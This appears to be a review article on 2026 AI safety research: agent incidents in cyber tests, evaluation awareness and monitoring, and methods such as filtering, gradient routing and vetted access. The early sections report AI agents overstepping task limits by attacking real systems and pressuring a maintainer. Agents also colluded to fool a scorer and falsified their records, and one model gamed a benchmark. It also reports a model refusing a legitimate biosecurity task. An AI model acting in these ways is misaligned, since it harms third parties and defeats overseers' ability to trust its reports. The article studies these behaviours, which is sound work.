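The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

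In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident with simulated tools, so nothing reached the real internet. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

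After about four additions of facts about the target, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 replays.

Anthropic's flat statement about the public internet worked better than these 16 additions. One likely reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI's additions were part of a long summary. The two tests also used different incidents, so placement may not explain the whole difference.

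Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

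Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid argument, from any of the models, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite view.

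These results are strong evidence that better information alone does not produce better conduct. Mythos 5 had good evidence, could interpret it correctly out of context, and often gave the right answer when questioned, but it attacked anyway. However, both teams started their replays partway through a run, after the model had spent a long time on the task. A model that gets accurate facts and clear limits at the beginning might behave better.

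Training also affected how the models used the information they had. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Employees found a version without that training more usable. Anthropic released that version, but now considers omitting the training a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released version averaged about 4.1.

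Training may also have encouraged the false belief that the surroundings were fake. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites, so a model that draws this conclusion is usually right. A similar hypothesis holds that models pick up expectations from stories about AI, but here the expectations would come from training tasks.

### When the scoring rules became the target

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

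Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

They did not know how OpenAI would score the flags, so they did not simply submit them. They inferred from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

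As far as METR knows, OpenAI never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received passing scores. Telling them how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but it would also have let them cheat successfully. The missing information affected what the agents did, but they were already trying to cheat.

A better remedy may be to let a model report that a task is impossible. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit grading flaws did so in 38% of runs. The ordinary version of Opus 4.8 was among the eight, so the difference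 probably came from training rather than the information available.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

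### Testing a model that suspects a test

Testers face a dilemma about how much to tell a model. If they reveal that they are testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, but if they mislead it about its situation, it may act on the false premise, as the Claude models did.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined two kinds of suspicion in 100 simulated security exercises. Suspecting that its surroundings are fake could make a model behave worse than it would in reality, while suspecting that researchers are testing its alignment could make it behave better. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

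| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they also raised the possibility of being in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

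Anthropic's simulations suggest that some of the improvement is real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided that a scenario was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and when they did decide that, they were less likely to do serious harm. Opus 5 still took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates are much higher than AISI's, partly because they cover more kinds of harm, such as deceiving a person, and partly because Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

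The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret, because the model might act differently if it thought the targets were real. It suspected so strongly that they weren't that the researchers left the model out of their replay of the July incident. Its attacks in the 100 exercises still broke the stated limits of the task, whether or not anyone could be hurt.

More realistic tests would help, but hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an agent in a closed-off environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

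Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. This may be harsh on a model that has correctly identified a fake target, but some models also say this during ordinary use, and Mythos 5 said it while attacking real systems. Testers can avoid part of the problem by stating clearly what the model may attack, since a model that stays within those limits does no harm even if it is wrong about what is real.

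### What a monitor should see

A model's false account of its situation can also mislead the systems that check it. Anthropic ran an AI monitor, designed to review transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

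In Google's accidental experiment with Gemini, the model's reasoning became less useful to monitors because it no longer mentioned the shortcuts the model took. Mythos 5's reasoning described its actions openly but made them look harmless.

Removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor caught the research model only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it noticed. Checking each transcript with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, but would probably also have raised more false alarms.

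## Can dangerous knowledge be reserved for trusted users?

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge from everyone, including a vaccine researcher who needs it. Training on everything leaves the knowledge in a model that anyone might jailbreak. A developer can instead give the knowledge only to users it has checked. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, but the public version, Fable 5.2, still contains the biology knowledge that its safeguards block. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give vetted users a model that has the knowledge and everyone else a model that lacks it.

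### Two copies of one model

The simplest way to reserve dangerous knowledge for trusted users is model branching, which needs no new technique. For example, a developer removes virology papers from the training data, trains a general model on the rest, and then continues training a copy of that model on the removed papers. The developer releases the original model to the public and gives the copy only to vetted laboratories. The public model never trained on the removed papers, so it resists attack as well as any other filtered model.

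The developer has to mix general text into the extra training, or the copy may lose other abilities while it learns virology. Roland and colleagues tested this approach as a comparison for their own method, using four batches of general text for every batch of specialised text.

Branching becomes expensive when there are several dangerous subjects. With four subjects, a developer would have to train and run 16 models (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) to offer every combination of access, and some would have few users. LoRA is cheaper because one general model can serve everybody with different small add-ons attached.

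A model may also learn a subject less well if the subject is introduced late in training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject may not work as well as including it in pretraining. Roland and colleagues found little difference, but specialised text made up only 1% of their data.

### One training step on biology, one on history

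Gradient routing keeps the separation inside a single model. Ordinary training uses the gradient, the slope of the prediction loss for each weight, to change every weight a little at each step. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the text, so that chosen data updates only chosen weights. In its simplest form, the rule for weight i is:

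wᵢ ← wᵢ − η mᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)

As before, L is the loss and η is the step size. The new term mᵢ is 1 if this text is allowed to change the weight and 0 otherwise.

In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "influenza" and "genome", into one part of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting that part damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers, and the team had to repair the model with a little more training. After this repair and an attempt to retrain the model on virology, the remaining damage was mostly to its virology predictions.

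Shilov and colleagues developed a gentler version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads (which pass information between words) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units (which process each word).

Suppose the next article is about how herpes viruses lie dormant in nerve cells. The model uses all its weights to predict the text, so it can draw on its general command of English. The training program calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for the general weights, so it updates only the biology weights.

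If the next article is about a medieval siege, the training program switches off the biology weights before the model predicts the text, and it updates only the general weights. Training without the biology weights also prepares the model to work after someone deletes them.

Some articles aren't confidently labeled either way. The model trains on these normally, and they can change any weight. After training, the developer deletes the biology weights to make the public version and keeps them in the version for vetted users.

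### Why mislabelled text does less harm

When an ordinary filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it. Gradient routing can still steer much of what the model learns from a missed paper into the removable weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled biology papers have trained the removable weights to predict biology text, those weights also help predict unlabelled papers. This leaves less error for the general weights to correct, so they learn less from the unlabelled papers.

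In one of the 2024 experiments, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the many that carry information between a model's layers. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the general weights instead of staying in the removable ones. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens for the largest model. After they deleted the Spanish weights, that model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights, compared with all of it if they had used a filter.

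The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that continued at larger sizes, it would ease the worry that a very large model could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses, but the tested models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

The Wikipedia experiment tested the method on a real classifier's mistakes. Articles on medicine or chemistry often contain biology without being labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with two filtered ones, one trained without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and earth science. As intended, their model was worse at biology than both, but it was better at the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered one. Those two models each needed 92 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on biology, while a model treated with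 the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. The method took about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

The Spanish test is easier for the method than real use would be, because the researchers removed labels at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as a paper that describes an outbreak mostly in statistical terms. The biology weights may be no better than the classifier at recognising such a paper. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

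### Four subjects in one model

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The developer can switch off or delete any module, so one training run with four modules gives sixteen possible configurations.

GRAM separates subjects less strictly than selective masking. In the main experiment, a virology text always updated the virology module, but about half the time it also updated the general weights. About a fifth of the general batches also used a randomly chosen module, so that the general weights would work with or without a module.

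Virology text that updates the general weights makes the whole model better, but it also leaves more virology behind when the module goes. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off with the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss ÷ its whole training

Suppose an ordinary model's loss on virology text is 2.79 after 5,000 training steps and 2.51 after all 10,000. If a GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.79, its compute ratio for virology is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5, meaning the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a ratio of 0.5 can mean a fairly small difference in loss. Here, the GRAM model's loss is only 11% higher than the fully trained ordinary model's.

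The team began with two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were removable, and a model with 26 million weights. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the team fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with a new model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
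| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branched copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored very close to filtering in every column and needed one training run instead of five. LoRA and branching scored lower on both the removed topics and the general topics, so some of the drop on the removed topics was a loss of general ability. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. Even the filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories.

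The more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text and its own module with 49 million weights.

GRAM again matched filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, and general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. With its virology module on, the model reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. LoRA did about as well as GRAM this time. Fine-tuning again undid most of the unlearning.

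The fine-tuning attack was mild, though. The attacker had about half a million tokens per subject, which is just over 1% of what the ordinary model had trained on and far less than the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used.

### When is GRAM better than LoRA?

If every document has a correct label and each customer needs only one subject, these results give a developer little reason to prefer GRAM to a filtered model with LoRA add-ons. GRAM did better in two other situations.

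The GRAM model combined subjects better than the LoRA model. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas the LoRA model got worse at everything when the researchers attached all its add-ons. This difference would matter to a biodefence laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity. But Roland and colleagues trained filtered models for only five of the sixteen configurations, so they haven't compared the other eleven with filtering.

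The researchers also tested missing labels by hiding half the labels in the training data for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, and after removal both still had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the forbidden subjects. GRAM let unlabelled text update the general weights and every module, and its ratio fell to 0.60 after the researchers deleted the modules. Its general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for the other two. The researchers had to shrink the modules considerably to get this result, and they again hid the labels at random.

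Roland and colleagues still don't know why GRAM combines subjects better, or whether absorption explains its advantage with missing labels.

### Larger models forget more and still know more

The team also tested GRAM and LoRA at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, training the larger models on more text. Both methods stayed close to filtering at every size. Like filtering, they removed more from larger models, so the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as size increased. At small sizes, most of what an ordinary model learns from a virology paper is probably general English, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger model learns more that is specific to virology, so filtering out those papers removes more of what it would have learned.

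A larger filtered model can be better at virology than a smaller one even when its compute ratio is lower. Suppose a small ordinary model ends with a loss of 3.0 on virology and its filtered counterpart with 3.2, while a large pair end with 2.2 and 2.6. The gap has doubled, but the large filtered model still predicts virology better than either small model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models were better, in absolute terms, at the subjects the method was meant to remove. The compute ratio doesn't measure what a model can help someone do, which is what a biosecurity official cares about.

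The larger models also recovered less when the researchers fine-tuned them, but the test became easier to pass as the models grew because the fine-tuning always used the same half-million tokens. That was about a fifth of each subject's training text at the smallest size and about a five-hundredth at the largest. The researchers also did only one run of each model at the two largest sizes.

No production model uses GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company hasn't applied it to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. All the tests measured how well models predict text, not how well they do useful work, and nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant without weakening the separation. For example, post-training that included answers about viruses might store some virology in the general weights. Some dangerous knowledge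 may also be too closely tied to ordinary biology for any method to separate them.

### When an agent can rebuild what was withheld

All of these methods assume that people without access can't easily get the same capability elsewhere. One reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge. Someone replied, much as Rathi and Radford argue, that a closed model's developer could see the large amount of extra text this would take.

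That answer doesn't cover specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. Some developers of these tools publish a paper but withhold the code and trained model, or share them only with approved users.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild three such tools. The two public ones are ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates the shapes. The third, which the researchers don't name for commercial reasons, is a closed program for designing drug-like molecules.

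Each agent had the training data, either the tool's full paper or only its abstract, and 12 hours on one modest AI chip without internet access. The researchers scored the result on one main function, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Closed molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
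| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The average attempt cost about $13 for the closed tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. Withholding the full paper made little difference. With only the abstract, the average score on ProteinMPNN fell from 92.2% to 84.5%, and scores on the closed tool didn't fall.

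No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high scores by submitting a list of known protein structures instead of a program that generates new ones. Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained the flat sheets found in nearly all of RFdiffusion3's. Twelve hours may have been too short, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero in the same time.

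The result for the closed tool is the most relevant to restricted access, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and a program can produce 100,000 valid molecules without any of them being a useful drug or an effective poison. Scores above 100% don't show that an agent improved on the original tool, because the agents were optimizing for that score and the tool's developers weren't.

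Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 on the closed tool. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain the results on the closed tool, but the low bar for success on that tool might.

Supplying the training data may have removed the hardest part of the job. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't guarantee control over a tool, and suggest more research on controlling dangerous data. Withholding the code may soon add little protection if a tool's training data is public, but it gives more protection if the tool was trained on private laboratory measurements.

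The study is weaker evidence about large language models, because ProteinMPNN is small enough to train in hours on one chip and nobody can rebuild Mythos 5.2 that way. Someone denied access to Mythos would more likely take an open-weight model and add the missing knowledge, at a cost similar to that described earlier for filtered models.

### Who gets access

Vetted access in 2026 usually starts with an application to the company that made the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May, announces access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October, describes an additional plan that lets eligible academic laboratories apply for sponsored access.

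The company decides which applicants have a good enough reason for access. This is quick and needs no new law, but it gives a private firm a say in who can do certain kinds of research with the best tools. Programmes built around laboratories and government partners also suit people who already work in those institutions. An independent researcher, or a doctor at a small clinic who has noticed an odd cluster of infections, may have an equally good reason but nobody to vouch for them.

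The public safeguards can also stop well-connected researchers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5 in their study of biological tools, but it refused the task. They were working with a government institute on a question about biosecurity. The same safeguards would presumably hinder a malicious user trying to rebuild a tool with Fable. But that user could instead use Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which attempted the task and scored 92% on ProteinMPNN.

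Checking an applicant's identity and employer also can't show what they intend to do, and a thief can steal an approved account. According to Roland and colleagues, most current programmes grant access to a whole model at once, so a stolen account exposes everything the model can do. With separate modules, a thief who stole an account approved for virology would get access to the virology module but not the cybersecurity one.

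## Should open and closed models be filtered differently?

Filtering matters more for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't vet users or screen conversations as a company that runs its own model can. Two researchers have publicly debated how useful filtering is in each case. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic (not the Wei of the Evo 2 study), has explained why the company chose other defences for its closed models. Kyle O'Brien, a co-lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, thinks Anthropic has not shown enough evidence and that its reasoning fails for open models regardless.

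### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Jerry Wei gave Anthropic's reasons on the social network X. He granted that filtering, if it worked, would protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities in those subjects fell relatively little. Broader filters had mixed results. He wrote that more research might have improved those results, but that this would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic wasn't sure that the lower risk would justify the loss to science.

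He also expects filtering to lose value as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic also tried filtering that kind of data and decided it didn't give enough assurance.

Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new jailbreak appears, the company can update the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

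Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had published encouraging results on filtering in August 2025, so some readers wondered what had changed. Possibly nothing had, since the "33% relative" reduction in those results was a drop of 2.9 percentage points on the weapons questions, which fits Jerry Wei's description of a relatively small effect.

Another participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4. The company wanted to keep the model below the ability level at which its policy requires stricter safeguards, but could not establish that it had succeeded. If this account is right, Anthropic set a demanding goal for filtering. A filter that makes an attacker's work slower and less reliable may still leave a very capable model above a fixed threshold, especially if the model has search tools. Anthropic could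 reasonably call such a filter inadequate for its purpose even if another developer found it useful.

Jerry Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might be worthwhile against other threats. For example, a misaligned model could learn from published papers how developers monitor and contain AI systems, and few legitimate users would miss those papers if they were filtered out.

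### What O'Brien wanted to know

O'Brien welcomed the account but said it had too little detail to settle anything. He asked how far dangerous abilities had fallen compared with related useful ones, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of checking. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook quizzes or had agents carry out expert tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

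The most important question may be what developers put in place of the text they remove. O'Brien's team replaced documents about biological threats with extra general biology, and he reports that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer that only deletes text will lose more of that knowledge and may blame filtering itself. Jerry Wei doesn't say in his post whether Anthropic replaced the text it removed.

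O'Brien's results don't refute the claim about lost science, though. His models had 6.9 billion parameters, and he tested the knowledge they retained with roughly college-level exams. Pharmaceutical companies pay for frontier models because the models can do much more than pass those exams. Nobody has published a test of how filtering affects that more advanced work.

He also questioned whether everyone needs the same model. If only a small group of scientists benefits from dual-use knowledge, while the risk comes from the general public, a developer could give more than 99% of users a filtered model and let registered biologists use a branched copy trained on the removed text. He guessed that the filtered model might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. This would answer much of Jerry Wei's objection about science, but the developer would have to run two models and decide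 who counts as a biologist.

O'Brien added that developers can debate these trade-offs at leisure only for closed models, where classifiers and monitoring are available as a fallback.

### If a model can search, is filtering redundant?

One reader turned Jerry Wei's remark about tools into a more general argument. Even if a perfect filter removed all dangerous knowledge from the weights and nothing else, an agent could still find that knowledge on the web and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer needs another safeguard, such as training the model not to use what it finds or monitoring its conversations. But a safeguard that stops a model from using dangerous knowledge it has looked up should also stop it from using dangerous knowledge it remembers, so the filter adds nothing.

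The last step doesn't hold for every method. A developer could block certain websites or run the model without a search tool. Either would cut off outside knowledge but not what the model remembers from training, which filtering would cover.

The step does hold for classifiers, since a classifier that checks the answer works the same way wherever the model got it. But it depends on the classifier working almost every time. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of harmful exchanges. An attacker who needs a single answer from an unfiltered model gets it 5% of the time. If the model has been filtered and must search for, read and explain four separate documents, the attacker has to get past the classifier four times. If the four checks were independent, the chance would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. They aren't independent, because a disguised request that gets past the classifier once will probably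 do so again, so the true chance is between that figure and 5%. Filtering would still help a closed model, but nobody has measured how much.

With open weights, the argument that filtering is redundant fails earlier. The attacker runs the model, so there is no monitor, and fine-tuning can undo any training against using what the model finds. Filtering is therefore not redundant for open models. But the first half of the argument still holds, because the attacker can also supply the missing documents, so filtering isn't enough on its own.

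A closed developer also has to consider theft, so how much it should filter depends partly on how well it can protect its weights.

Knowledge may also leave a closed model through its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its open model Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that happened, the open model's developer would have to filter text written by another company's model as well as text from the web.

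### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026 O'Brien was worried that open developers were treating filtering as a robust solution. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, since an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing subject or paste text about it into a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had reported both weaknesses, but he now thought too much of the paper's effort had gone into showing what filtering could do and too little into attacking it.

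O'Brien had changed his mind about one of the paper's arguments. The paper had argued that someone with a search tool could find the dangerous documents without help, so a model that merely repeated their contents would add little. O'Brien called this a mistake from the era of chatbots. He wrote that he knows how to program and still gets enormous help from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, an agent could greatly help an attacker who already has all the right papers.

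He wants a model that resists learning the forbidden subject and resists reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and he describes the missing science as very hard.

The most promising recent result is still far from that goal. By suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi raised the fine-tuning needed to restore it in their largest model from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. That is a roughly twentyfold increase, but 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model trained on. They also tested only fine-tuning, not what the model could do with a medical paper in its prompt.

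### What open developers have done

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are the best-known case of a developer filtering for biosecurity before an open release. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. Its researchers then acted as a well-equipped attacker in the study of worst-case risks mentioned earlier. They trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser available. For cyber risk, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment.

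The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of what the company calls High capability in both subjects. It might have slightly increased the biological ability available from open models, but OpenAI judged that this would not substantially advance the frontier. The result contributed to the decision to release.

This kind of test measures the right thing because it combines fine-tuning with search, as a serious attacker would, but it doesn't isolate the filter's contribution. The release looked acceptable because the whole model was weaker than o3, and a stronger model with the same filter might have failed. The comparison with other open models also covers only a single moment in 2025.

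Moonshot published a comparison with and without filtering. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that before the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyber-related data but kept general coding material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that hacking ability had risen as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced the rise to security content in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and cut both.

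In Moonshot's test, an agent gets the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, that has a known flaw, and must build a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the previous model's score.

| Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
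| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Hacking ability rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.2 points without the filter, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the increase.

There are two likely reasons for the small effect. First, Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot was adding to a model that had finished pretraining. Second, attacking software draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may suit biology better than cybersecurity, because a rare fact about a virus may come from a few dozen papers, while a good programmer who has never studied hacking can learn a lot about it by reading code.

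Other tests confirm that the released model is a capable attacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the two models perform about equally on three new simulated networks, making K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach that level. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and AISI had estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber work. Refusals don't make up for what the filter left in. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when British and American government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

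Two other open releases show how much practice varies. Beam, from the American company Reflection, had no filter aimed at dangerous science and relies on post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the model scored 52% on 107 questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection still rated the biological risk of release as limited, because it asks only whether a model adds materially to the risk from comparable open models, and GLM-5.2 had already scored 56.4%. An outside security company tested release candidates of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 for usefulness in hacking and found them well behind other common open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the safety team saw no reason to block the release.

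Comparing a new model with those already available is sensible for any single decision, since withholding Beam would not have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer. But if every developer does this, the general level of capability can keep rising in small steps, none of which counts as a material increase. Moonshot's stated rule, which aims to keep its open releases no better at hacking than the best models already available, has a similar weakness. According to Maier, the company points out that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. The limit therefore rises whenever a company releases a stronger closed model.

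### "Filtered" as a label

One commenter answered O'Brien's warning by saying that companies that advertise data filtering tend to publish poor models under the name of a good one, to gain the reputation that comes with openness. O'Brien disagreed and gave Moonshot as an example. He wrote that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of safetywashing (making a product look safer than it is), because the effect on its own test was weak and the headlines said only that it had curbed the model's hacking ability. But he thought K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss, and AISI's results support him.

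The charge of safetywashing has more merit. "Filtered" can mean removing pornography, as with Beam, or thousands of virology papers, and the word doesn't indicate how the filtering affected the model. But critics could judge Moonshot's filter only because Moonshot published both scores, and most developers publish neither. Maier suggests asking other companies for the same comparison, which would do more to discourage empty claims than criticising Moonshot would.

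### The case for unrestricted open models

Much of what outsiders know about AI safety comes from models they could download. The studies of unlearning and of censored Chinese models, for example, needed the weights. Some of this work also requires a model that has the dangerous knowledge, because researchers can't use a model that never learned virology to test a method for removing it.

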